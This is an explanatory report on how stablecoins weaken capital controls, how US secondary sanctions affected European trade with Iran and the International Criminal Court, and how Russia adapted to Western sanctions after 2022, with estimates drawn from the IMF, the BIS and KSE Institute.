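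She could also skip the domestic exchange and buy tokens from a neighbour who receives them from relatives overseas. Her bank would see only a payment between two residents. No local money leaves the country, but the country loses the use of the neighbour's dollars, which might otherwise have gone through a local bank and added to the central bank's reserves.

### How much money moves

In *Stablecoins*, an August 2026 speech, the IMF's first deputy managing director, Dan Katz, put the value of all stablecoins at around $300 billion, nearly 99 percent of it in dollars. The total nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025 but has barely grown in the past year. Katz said some sources put stablecoin transactions in 2025 at more than $30 trillion, of which $6.1 trillion crossed a border. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counted only $390 billion of payments that year.

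These figures measure different things. With $30 trillion in transactions on a stock of $300 billion, the average token changed hands about a hundred times in the year. Most of this turnover was trading in other crypto assets, and Adrian and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of transactions to bots and other automated systems. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (Aldasoro, Frost and Ito, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 1 percent of the raw value remains after removing such activity. The cross-border total also depends on guesses about where the owners of anonymous addresses live. The $390 billion figure is based on the purpose of transfers and the $6.1 trillion figure on their destination, so one is not a share of the other.

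To enforce capital controls, a finance ministry needs to know how much of its residents' savings has left the country. The payments figure misses savers who buy tokens and hold them, and the cross-border figure counts every transfer when a trader sends the same tokens abroad and back ten times, although no savings have moved. The $300 billion outstanding limits how much people worldwide can hold in tokens at one time, but more money may have passed through tokens on its way to foreign bank accounts.

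Reuter's *Decrypting Crypto* (2025) used AI and machine learning to estimate where the parties to $2 trillion of stablecoin transactions in 2024 were located. North America had the largest flows, at $633 billion, followed by Asia and the Pacific at $519 billion. Relative to GDP, flows were largest in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 7.7 percent, and in Africa and the Middle East, at 6.7 percent. North America sent out more than it received, especially when the dollar was rising, which suggests that foreigners were buying tokens to get dollars. According to Spill's *How stablecoins are extending the monetary power of the United States*, the estimate leaves out Tron and Solana, two blockchains that are popular in emerging economies. If so, the regional percentages are probably too low. They measure transfers, so they don't mean that Latin Americans moved 7.7 percent of their income abroad.

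### Do controls reduce the flow?

The most detailed test comes from Auer, Lewrick and Paulick (2025), in *DeFiying gravity?*, who estimated flows of Bitcoin, Ether, USDT and USDC between 184 countries from 2017 to mid-2024. They started from transfers between crypto exchanges and divided them among countries by where each exchange's users seemed to be. If 56 percent of an exchange's traffic came from the United States, they assigned 56 percent of its flows there. They then used a gravity model, a standard tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries. In simplified form:

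flow(i,j,t) = exp[a(i,t) + g(j,t) + h(i,j) + b × C(i,j,t−1)] × u(i,j,t)

Here *a* captures everything that affected the sending country *i* in quarter *t*, such as a recession, and *g* does the same for the receiving country *j*. *h* captures the lasting ties between the two countries, and *u* is everything left over. *C* is 1 if the pair tightened capital controls in the previous quarter, −1 if it loosened them and 0 if nothing changed. If controls work, *b* should be negative.

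| After controls tighten | All countries | Between emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| Lending between banks | No significant change | About 10% lower |
| Bitcoin | About 25% higher | About 25% higher |
| USDC | About 5% higher | No significant change |
| USDT | No significant change | No significant change |

Controls reduced bank lending between emerging markets, as governments intend, and some of the money seems to have moved into Bitcoin. The evidence on stablecoins is weaker. The best estimate is that controls reduced USDT flows between emerging markets by 3 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. It is therefore possible that controls slow USDT almost as much as bank lending.

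Later work is consistent with the main finding. In *Dollarisation and monetary control*, Hofmann, Mehrotra and Paulick (2026) compared more than 130 economies and found that restrictions on capital and foreign exchange had little effect on stablecoin flows, though they did hold down foreign-currency deposits at banks. The BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) reports that stablecoin inflows were about the same in countries that restrict cross-border stablecoin use as in countries that don't. The BIS comparison is hard to interpret because governments are most likely to impose restrictions where people most want dollars. Equal inflows could mean that the restrictions failed, or that they reduced inflows that would otherwise have been higher.

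Token prices suggest that capital controls still have some force. If people could move unlimited money out through tokens, traders would close any gap between the price of a dollar token and the official exchange rate. But Aldasoro and colleagues found large, persistent gaps for the currencies of emerging economies with capital controls and multiple exchange rates. If a token costs 8 percent more than an official dollar, a saver has reason to buy it only if she expects to lose more than 8 percent by keeping her money at home. The premium works much like Malaysia's exit levy, except that token sellers collect it instead of the government. Leaky controls can therefore still give a central bank some freedom to set interest rates.

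### China's ban

China has gone further than most governments to protect its capital controls from crypto trading. Auer and colleagues cite an estimate by Hu, Lee and Putniņš that capital flight made up more than a quarter of the volume on Chinese Bitcoin exchanges. The government banned cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021 and reasserted the ban in February 2026. It has also developed a digital yuan, the e-CNY, as a state-backed alternative.

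Aldasoro and colleagues judge that China's ban has effectively kept stablecoins out of the domestic financial system. Auer and colleagues found that cross-border crypto activity shifted from China to other large emerging markets, including India, Indonesia and Türkiye, as Chinese rules tightened. But they locate an exchange's users by where they appear to be, so a Chinese trader who disguised his location would be counted in another country, and the real decline in China may be smaller.

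China kept most of its control but denied its residents whatever cheaper payments stablecoins might have offered. Few governments could copy its ban, which depends on a capable bureaucracy and on control over the digital services people would use to reach an exchange. Where enforcement is weaker, Aldasoro and colleagues expect trading to continue between individuals and on offshore exchanges.

### How far dollarization could go

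Dollarization means that people save, pay or set prices in dollars instead of their own currency. In *How Stablecoins Can Improve Payments and Global Finance*, Adrian, Miccoli and Sugimoto (2025) argue that official limits on foreign currency and the need for physical cash have so far held dollarization back, and that stablecoins weaken both restraints. A saver with a smartphone can buy stablecoins at any hour, so a loss of confidence could drain local deposits much faster than when people had to queue at banks.

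Aldasoro and colleagues set out three scenarios. In "niche adoption", stablecoins remain mainly a tool for crypto trading, though some people in countries such as Argentina and Lebanon save in them, and central banks keep most of their influence. In "digital dollarisation", people first use dollar stablecoins to receive payments from abroad, and later large shops quote prices in them and local banks offer savings accounts in them. The central bank's interest rate gradually affects less of the economy, and local savings finance the US government because issuers invest their reserves in its debt. In "domestic stablecoin integration", governments license stablecoins in their own currencies and connect them to national payment systems. Aldasoro and colleagues give no probabilities, but consider the first two scenarios more plausible in the near term because many governments lack the capacity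 for the third.

The market's size supports the first scenario for now. Banks outside the United States hold about $14 trillion of dollar liabilities, more than forty times the value of all stablecoins, and stablecoin growth has slowed. But a market that is small globally can still be large for one country. Katz expected the greatest effect where people want dollars and can't easily get them, which describes many countries with capital controls. Tokens would mostly replace other dollars in economies that already use dollars widely, such as El Salvador, where bank deposits and credit have continued to grow.

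Defenders of stablecoins also say that people use them to flee bad policy, and the data largely support this. Auer and colleagues found that when the sending country's inflation was in the top quarter of their sample, USDC flows were about 50 percent larger and USDT flows nearly 20 percent larger. The BIS itself accepts that competition from foreign tokens can push governments towards stable prices and better payment systems. This is good reason to think that some loss of control would benefit citizens, but the government still loses control, and may do so for a long time. Hofmann and colleagues found that dollarization tends to persist once established, although moderate use of dollar deposits has done little measurable damage to how monetary policy works.

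The strongest practical reply to the warning is that governments can regulate the points where people convert between dollar tokens and local currency. Wages and taxes are mostly in local currency, so most holders must eventually use an exchange or a bank. The IMF advises governments to extend capital controls to these businesses and require them to report, and South Africa's central bank has begun by collecting data from firms that hold tokens for customers. The BIS finds that barring domestic firms from handling unapproved tokens helps to a degree. But regulating conversion works only while people need to convert. If shops and suppliers accept dollar tokens directly, as they accept dollar banknotes in many countries, the tokens can circulate without passing through a regulated firm. Katz thinks payments by AI agents may also speed adoption.

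Local-currency tokens could make the problem worse. If a rand token and a dollar token run on the same blockchain, users can swap one for the other through a computer program, without a bank or currency dealer. Katz warned that tokens meant to compete with the dollar could make dollars easier to get. This is a serious problem for the third scenario, and the IMF's answer is to also apply controls where the swaps happen on the blockchain. In South Africa the danger is still remote, since dollar tokens have few users and rand tokens even fewer.

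### Who can freeze the tokens

An unhosted wallet protects a saver from her own bank but not from the issuer, which can freeze the tokens at any address. Issuers have done this in many cases, according to the BIS. Circle, an American company, must obey American courts and sanctions. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens and specifies which reserves they may hold. Tether is based in El Salvador, but it keeps nearly three-quarters of its reserves in short-term US government debt or loans secured by it. SUERF's *The geopolitics of stablecoins* argues that this reliance on American-regulated reserves, compliance rules and dollar clearing gives Washington leverage even over foreign financial centres that host stablecoin businesses.

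The saver's own government has no such leverage. It can ask issuers for help, but most issuers are outside its jurisdiction, and they generally don't know where their holders live. Some of the control it loses therefore goes to savers, who can hold dollars against its wishes. Some goes to the issuers and the United States, which can stop savers from using those dollars. Dollar banknotes gave the United States no comparable power over individual holders abroad.

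Tether and Circle account for about 90 percent of the stablecoin market, but they are a weaker chokepoint than dollar clearing because a holder who fears a freeze can switch to Bitcoin or cash beforehand. Neither works as well as a stablecoin, since Bitcoin's price swings widely and cash is hard to send abroad. A company under American sanctions can use dollar tokens to avoid American banks, but it may lose the money as soon as the issuer identifies its address.

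## American sanctions and European companies: Iran and the International Criminal Court

European companies could legally trade with Iran under their own countries' laws in 2018, and their governments wanted them to continue. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions in August and November. Britain, France and Germany thought Iran would keep to the limits only if it still benefited from trade, and EU law prohibited European companies from complying with the restored sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway, and the EU's trade in goods with the country fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

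### Why a bank refuses a lawful customer

If a German company sells packaging machines to a factory in Iran and invoices in dollars, the New York banks that clear the payment must block it, and the German bank that sent it may also have broken American law. Banks knew the penalties could be large. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and paid nearly $9 billion over dollar payments for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It also lost part of its dollar clearing for a year.

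A European company trading with Iran could invoice in euros so that no American bank takes part, but secondary sanctions are meant to stop this trade too. The US Treasury can bar a foreign bank from holding accounts at American banks if it handles significant business for Iranians on the US sanctions list. The foreign bank would then lose most of its dollar business, including payments for customers that have never dealt with Iran.

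The bank therefore weighs one client's fees against its whole dollar business. If it earns €200,000 a year from Iranian payments and €500 million from dollar business, serving Iran is profitable only if the chance of losing a year's dollar business is below 1 in 2,500. The bank would also have to find out who really owns each Iranian customer, and the checks could cost more than the fees. Refusing all Iranian business is cheaper, even though American law exempts food and medicine. Sanctions lawyers call this overcompliance. Once the bank has refused, the machine maker can't get paid, so it hardly matters whether it wants to stay.

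Manufacturers with American customers faced a similar choice of their own. Say a firm earns €50 million in Iran and €400 million in the United States, and puts the chance of exclusion from the American market at *p*. If it leaves Iran, it earns €400 million. If it stays, it can expect 50 + (1 − *p*) × 400. Staying is better only if *p* is below 50/400, or 12.5 percent. A European fine *F* for leaving changes the condition to:

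p < (50 + F) / 400

A €10 million fine raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 15 percent. The fine would have to exceed €150 million to keep the firm in Iran when it faces a 50 percent chance of exclusion. Actual penalties were far smaller. According to In Principle's *US secondary sanctions*, only a few EU countries had set any, and Germany's maximum was €500,000, which would raise the threshold to 12.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the firm cares only about average earnings, but a firm that would go bankrupt if excluded will leave at a lower risk of exclusion.

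The French oil company Total agreed in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, and that it would stay only if the United States gave it a waiver. It did not receive one and left, having spent less than €40 million on the project.

### The blocking statute and Bank Melli

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, when American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya threatened European companies. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group that the United States later sanctioned, explains that the statute prohibits EU companies and residents from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. Under the statute, foreign judgments based on those laws have no effect in the EU, and companies can sue for losses the laws cause them. A company that would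 be seriously harmed by disobeying those laws can ask the European Commission for an exemption. The Commission added the restored American sanctions on Iran to the annex in August 2018.

A company could easily avoid the prohibition by leaving Iran and giving a commercial reason, or none. The EU's Court of Justice first dealt with this problem in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. Telekom had cancelled its telephone contracts with the bank's German branch after Washington put the bank back on its sanctions list (Mayer Brown, 2021).

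The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. Vinge's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021) explains that a customer can rely on the ban in a civil case. Companies may still end contracts without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that sanctions were the motive, the company must prove that they weren't. If it can't, a national court can order it to keep performing the contract. Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) treats this remedy as a central result of the case.

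The judges added that this remedy must not cause the company disproportionate losses, and that it matters whether the company had asked for an exemption. These limits are fair to companies but weaken the statute, because the companies most exposed to American pressure have the best defence for giving in to it. The Commission itself exempted Clearstream, a securities depository owned by Deutsche Börse, so that it could comply with American sanctions against an Iranian-owned shareholder. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2023. The judges' earlier ruling gave sanctioned customers a legal claim, but it came three years after most of the trade had gone.

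### INSTEX

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company in Paris called INSTEX to allow trade with Iran without banks having to send money into or out of the country. Suppose a Danish firm sells €1 million of insulin to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian importer buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. The importer pays the Danish firm, and the hospital pays the pistachio grower in rials. INSTEX and an Iranian partner company keep matching accounts so that both sellers are paid.

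This works only as long as Iran sells as much through the channel as it buys. Europe had mainly bought oil, and Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* reports that those purchases ended in May 2019, when Washington cancelled a set of waivers. In 2019 the EU sold Iran about €4.5 billion of goods and bought only about €0.7 billion, so most European exports had no matching Iranian sale.

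INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth around €500,000, in March 2020. EU exports to Iran in 2019 averaged about that much per hour. In March 2023, the ten European governments that by then owned INSTEX closed it. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals for political reasons and reported strong demand from European exporters in *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

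Iran's refusals may well explain why there was only one deal, but not why the channel was so limited from the start. It concentrated on humanitarian goods, which American sanctions already exempted, and offered Iran no way to sell oil. It did not hire its first real team until the second half of 2019, more than a year after the American withdrawal.

### Sanctions on a court in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials and on those who assist them. European governments wanted the court to keep working, and they had legal authority over local banks and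 telephone companies. The sanctions tested whether these governments could guarantee bank accounts and email for a lawful institution and its staff.

The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official on the list. He lost access to his Microsoft email account and his British bank accounts, and moved his correspondence to Proton, a Swiss provider. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge listed in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. His colleague Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards. Visa and Mastercard, both American, handle most card payments in Europe, and some European banks closed accounts of their own accord. The ban is so broad that OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, had to issue a special permit, *General License No. 6*, before anyone subject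 to American law could supply a listed person with food or medicine for personal use.

Microsoft disputes part of this account. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both statements are compatible with Khan losing his account, since the court itself was not yet under sanctions. Neither establishes who disconnected him or whether Microsoft would have kept serving the court if he had stayed connected.

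The court paid its staff in advance for the rest of 2025. That autumn it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state. Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), an interview with the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton, cites a court official's estimate that over 90 percent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

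American pressure also affected European suppliers. In September 2026, with wider sanctions expected, the Dutch cloud and email provider ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The same month, Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported that Microsoft had withdrawn too. The evidence for this is weak because the report's only source is a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian state agency TASS. If the report is true, Microsoft left before the United States had sanctioned the court itself.

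### From October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. The measures cut it off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their ties, as Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’*. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), issued the same day, announced four licences that allow certain dealings to continue, including some involving telecommunications and business software. The software licence has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). The court may therefore keep American software after the six months, but Washington can withdraw the licence at any time.

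Organisations began to leave well before the deadline. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) describes a survey of 100 non-profit groups by Dutch and German journalists. The survey found that at least 20 human rights organisations had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court, which relies on such groups for evidence and for contact with victims.

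European governments condemned the sanctions but disagreed about the blocking statute. The heads of five European Parliament bodies asked the Commission to use it, and the court's registrar complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels had left companies uninformed, as Faggionato (2026) reported in *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*. In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The Commission has since published a notice encouraging EU companies to keep serving the court. But on 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again declined to say whether the Commission would activate the statute, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He said there was still room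 for diplomacy.

One of the American licences expires on 7 April 2027. To activate the statute, the Commission must add the American order to the annex. The European Parliament and member states normally have two months to object, so unless they waive that period, the Commission must act by early February for the statute to apply by 7 April. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to add the order before the licence expires.

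Sexton doubts that the statute would work, because most EU companies would rather pay a European fine than risk losing access to the American financial system. The machine maker's calculation supports his view for banks and multinationals. A small Dutch software firm with no American customers has much less to lose, so a fine could change its decision, but it would still need a bank willing to accept the court's money. Sexton also suggests that the Dutch government guarantee companies against the effects of American sanctions. In the earlier example, if a government promised to cover half of the €400 million, the firm would stay at any risk below 25 percent. That is a larger effect than any fine set by European countries would have.

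### The anti-coercion instrument

The blocking statute exposes Europe's own companies to penalties. Since December 2023 the EU has also had an anti-coercion instrument, which lets it act against the foreign state applying the pressure. The instrument applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

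Under the procedure, the Commission first examines the case, which should normally take no more than four months. Member states then have eight weeks, or ten in exceptional cases, to decide whether coercion exists. They vote by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. The EU must next try to negotiate an end to the pressure. If this fails, the Commission proposes countermeasures, which it should aim to have ready within six months, and member states vote again.

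The instrument's full process can take about a year. In 2018 the United States gave companies 90 or 180 days to leave Iran, depending on the business, and in 2026 it gave them about 180 days to stop dealing with the court. If the Commission and member states used all the time allowed, they would only just have decided that coercion existed when the companies' deadline arrived. The instrument may still deter a government that expects a long dispute. But it fits the court's case poorly because the Commission would have to show that Washington was pressing the EU or a member state, whereas the sanctions target an independent international organisation.

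### Did Europe lack the means?

Some critics argue that Europe lacked will and suitable institutions more than it lacked means. SWIFT is in Belgium, and so is Euroclear, the securities depository that held most of the Russian central bank reserves the EU later froze. Yet when SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks in November 2018 under American pressure, the Commission called the decision regrettable and took no further action.

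Other decisions that year support the critics. The European Investment Bank, which EU governments own, resisted a request to lend in Iran because it raised much of its money on dollar markets. When Iran wanted to withdraw €300 million in cash from a bank in Hamburg, Germany's central bank changed its rules so it could refuse. China had long used another approach, sending Iranian oil payments through the Bank of Kunlun, which had little to lose from further US sanctions because the United States had already cut it off in 2012. Europe never built such a bank, although even Kunlun restricted its Iranian business in late 2018.

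Control of SWIFT alone would not have saved the EU's trade with Iran. Iranian banks could have kept sending messages, but European banks that feared for their dollar accounts would not have acted on them. To change their minds, the EU would have had to threaten American banks in return. Its trade in goods with the United States was about 30 times its trade with Iran, and most of its members relied on American military protection. European governments wanted the Iranian trade, but not enough to put those ties at risk. They kept formal control of their economies throughout but had no effective control over whether this trade continued.

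The critics have a stronger case on the International Criminal Court. It spends about €200 million a year, mostly in euros, and has ordinary needs such as payroll, rent and email. European governments could run its computer systems themselves and hold its money at a state-owned bank with no American business. But its suppliers' banks could still refuse payments from that account.

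## Russia since 2022: how far sanctions reach and how a target keeps control

European governments, which had failed to shield their companies from American sanctions on Iran, joined the United States in sanctioning Russia after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They wanted Russia to stop the war, or at least to have less money and fewer weapons to fight it. The Russian government wanted to keep fighting without a banking collapse or serious shortages at home. Russia was one of the world's three largest oil producers, so the sanctioning governments also had to decide how much harm to their own economies they would accept.

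### The measures, from reserves to oil companies

Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze the Russian central bank's reserves in their jurisdictions, roughly $300 billion of its total of about $640 billion. A central bank's euro bonds exist as entries in the books of a depository such as Euroclear in Brussels. To sell a bond, the central bank must instruct the depository, and EU law now required Euroclear to refuse Russia's instructions. After 2014 Russia had moved much of its money out of dollars, but a good part of it went into euros, which proved no safer. Russia could still use its yuan and its gold, which it stored at home.

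In March the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. It left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, because European companies paid for Russian energy through them; Sberbank was cut off in June. Inside Russia, bank cards kept working after Visa and Mastercard left, because a Russian system had processed domestic card payments since 2015.

More than 30 countries also stopped selling Russia advanced chips, aircraft parts and other technology with military uses. The American controls applied even to some goods made abroad with American technology, including chips from Taiwan.

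Oil was harder to restrict, because a sudden loss of Russian exports would have raised prices for everyone. The EU waited until December 2022 to ban most seaborne imports of Russian crude. At the same time, the G7 introduced a price cap meant to keep the oil flowing to other buyers while reducing Russia's earnings. Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Insurers based mainly in London and Europe covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean shipping, which made marine insurance look like a chokepoint. The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026.

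The oil price cap depended on paperwork. A Greek shipowner could carry a cargo if the trader certified a price of $59 a barrel, but had little way to check whether the buyer was paying another $15 labelled as freight or insurance. Russia could also avoid the cap by using ships and insurers outside the G7's authority.

In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled significant business for Russia's military suppliers. In June 2024 it extended the threat to banks serving most sanctioned Russian companies. The same kind of threat had driven European banks out of Iran. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third year on year in the first quarter of 2024, and many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments. Russian importers turned to small regional banks and intermediaries, which charged for the risk.

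On 22 October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which together accounted for about half of Russia's crude exports. Foreign banks and refiners that dealt with them now risked sanctions themselves. Some large Indian refiners stopped buying from them, the discount on Russian crude rose above $20 a barrel, and Lukoil put its foreign business up for sale. Russia still sold most of the oil. A year later it was exporting 5.3 million barrels of crude a day, according to the *Russia Chartbook* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group that favours tougher sanctions and so has no reason to overstate Russia's exports.

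### How Russia stopped the run on the rouble

Freezing the reserves was meant to stop the central bank from defending the rouble, which fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to 120 in the second week of March. On 28 February the central bank had raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent, and the government had ordered exporters to sell 80 percent of their foreign earnings for roubles. Russians could withdraw no more than $10,000 in foreign currency from existing foreign-currency accounts and had to take anything above that in roubles. Brokers could not sell Russian securities on behalf of foreign investors.

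As in Britain in 1992, a higher interest rate could not have been enough by itself, because 20 percent a year pays savers only about 1.7 percent a month. But once the other rules had made dollars hard to get, the higher rate gave savers a reason to keep roubles in the bank.

The compulsory sales replaced the frozen reserves as a source of dollars. An oil company that earned $100 million from a refinery in Rotterdam had to sell $80 million of it for roubles within three working days, so the market received a steady supply of dollars. Meanwhile, export controls and the departure of foreign companies cut Russia's imports, so importers needed fewer dollars. By late June the rouble traded near 52 to the dollar, stronger than before the war. By then the central bank had returned its interest rate to 9.5 percent, and the government had dropped the compulsory sales.

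Like Malaysia in 1998, Russia gave up free capital movement to regain control of its interest rate and its currency. But foreigners kept buying Russia's oil and gas at very high prices, an advantage Malaysia lacked. Russia's current account surplus, roughly what a country earns abroad beyond what it spends there, was well over $200 billion in 2022. This equaled more than two-thirds of its frozen reserves, and much of the money came from the countries that had frozen them. Russia's controls are therefore weak evidence of how an oil importer would cope with a similar freeze.

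### New suppliers and older tankers

Russia shifted much of its Western trade to or through other countries. India bought almost no Russian crude before the war, but by 2023 Russia supplied more than a third of its crude imports. China became Russia's main supplier of cars, machinery and electronics. Western chips arrived through Hong Kong, Türkiye and Central Asia, often after several resales. The Russian government also legalized importing branded goods without the brand owner's consent.

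Export controls raised the price of restricted goods in Russia more than they reduced the supply. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised prices on these goods by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for others. The increase was a minor problem for the Russian army, which would pay almost any price for a missile chip, but it might force a civilian manufacturer to cancel an investment.

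Companies with obscure owners bought ageing tankers to carry Russian oil sold above the price cap. They registered the ships in countries with lax oversight and insured them in Russia or with little-known firms. KSE Institute estimated in 2024 that Russia had spent about $10 billion on this shadow fleet. Western governments responded by sanctioning individual ships, and the EU had listed almost 600 by the end of 2025. In October 2026, according to KSE Institute, the shadow fleet carried 78 percent of Russia's seaborne crude exports and a third of its petroleum products. Control of insurance gave Western governments leverage over Russia's oil exports for perhaps a year, until Russia assembled a substitute. Coastal states now risk spills from old tankers whose insurers may not pay.

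### Why the early forecasts were wrong

In April 2022 the IMF expected Russian output to fall by 8.5 percent that year, and the World Bank expected a fall of 11.2 percent. Russia's central bank expected a fall of 8 to 10 percent. The statistics office first put the actual fall at 2.1 percent and later revised it to less than 1.5 percent. Output then grew by about 4 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, largely because the government spent heavily on the war.

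Forecasters had expected a longer financial panic and an earlier loss of oil sales. Their error is some evidence of how well Russia's defences worked, but it doesn't measure what sanctions cost the economy. Before the invasion the IMF had forecast growth of 2.8 percent for 2022, so output was roughly 4 percent below the forecast, even though high oil prices should have helped. GDP is also a poor guide to living standards in wartime, because producing a shell for the war adds as much to it as producing a tractor of the same price.

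By 2026 the war boom had faded. Output in the third quarter was 1.0 percent higher than a year earlier. Inflation was 6.9 percent in October, against a target of 4 percent, and the central bank held its interest rate at 14 percent. Sanctions account for only part of this, because war spending, a shortage of workers and Ukrainian strikes on refineries would have raised prices anyway.

### What a discount costs, and what the oil price gives back

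Oil sanctions mostly work by making buyers demand a discount for the extra trouble and risk. The annual cost to Russia is the discount multiplied by the quantity sold:

$10 a barrel × 5 million barrels a day × 365 days = $18.25 billion

In October 2026 the discount on Russian oil against Brent, the usual benchmark, was $22.3 a barrel, according to KSE Institute. On 5.3 million barrels a day, that comes to about $3.7 billion for the month. This is enough to matter, although some of the money stays with Russian-owned traders and shipping companies that buy at the low price and resell at a higher one. Russia would also have lost a little of it without sanctions, because its main crude is heavier and contains more sulphur than Brent.

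The sanctioning states can widen the discount on Russian oil, but they don't set the world price. In 2026 war with Iran disrupted oil exports from the Gulf and pushed prices up sharply. The average price on which Russia taxes its oil rose from $53.7 a barrel in October 2025 to $101.5 in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета выросли в ноябре на 45% год к году* (2026). Both prices include the discount. On 5 million barrels a day, that rise is worth about $87 billion over a full year, nearly five times the cost of a $10-a-barrel discount.

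By KSE Institute's count, Russia earned $21.1 billion from oil exports in October, $3.6 billion more than in September. In November the budget's oil and gas revenue reached 768.6 billion roubles ($9.4 billion), nearly 45 percent more than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). Oil and gas now supply about a fifth of the budget's income. The Finance Ministry raised its daily purchases of foreign currency more than sixfold in October because revenue was higher than it had planned for, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Currency Buying Spree Set to Pressure Ruble as Oil Revenues Rise* (2026).

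Yet over the first ten months of 2026, oil and gas revenue was 14 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. KSE Institute attributes this to government payments to refiners for selling fuel at home for less than they could get abroad. The payments rise with export prices. In October the government returned about 580 billion roubles to oil companies through these and similar payments.

The government has also spent more than it planned. The deficit for January to October was 5.23 trillion roubles, or 2.3 percent of GDP, against an original plan of 3.6 trillion for the whole year, according to Charter'97's *Russia's Budget Deficit Has Increased* (2026). The government has since raised its full-year target to 7.3 trillion. Many Western governments run larger deficits relative to GDP, but they can borrow from foreigners. Russia borrows mainly from its own banks, which borrow heavily from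 the central bank around the days when the government sells bonds. The outstanding total of these loans has exceeded 6 trillion roubles on such days. Russia can keep financing the war this way for some time, and its citizens pay through inflation and high interest rates.

### The dispute over the frozen reserves

Western governments have frozen about €260 billion of Russia's reserves but have not agreed on whether they may spend the money. Most of it is at Euroclear, which held €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of June 2026, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Most of the bonds among these assets have matured into cash, which Euroclear invests. Euroclear owes Russia no interest on the cash, so the earnings legally belong to Euroclear.

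The EU takes most of those earnings for Ukraine but leaves the underlying Russian assets untouched. In 2025 the earnings came to €5 billion, of which Euroclear set aside €3.3 billion for the EU (Euroclear, *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025*, 2026). In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to repay the loans from this income, again without using the assets themselves.

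In 2025 the European Commission proposed to go further with a "reparations loan". Euroclear would lend its Russian cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid for war damage. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear, so supporters argued that the EU would not be confiscating anything. But if a court or a peace settlement required the money to be returned early, someone would have to find tens of billions of euros at once.

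Belgium feared it would be that someone. Its government demanded firm guarantees from the other members and warned that Russia would retaliate against the roughly €16 billion that Euroclear's clients had in Russia. It also argued that other central banks might withdraw their money from Euroclear. Some evidence supports a milder form of this worry. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years after the freeze, about twice their usual amount, although the euro's share of world reserves has barely moved.

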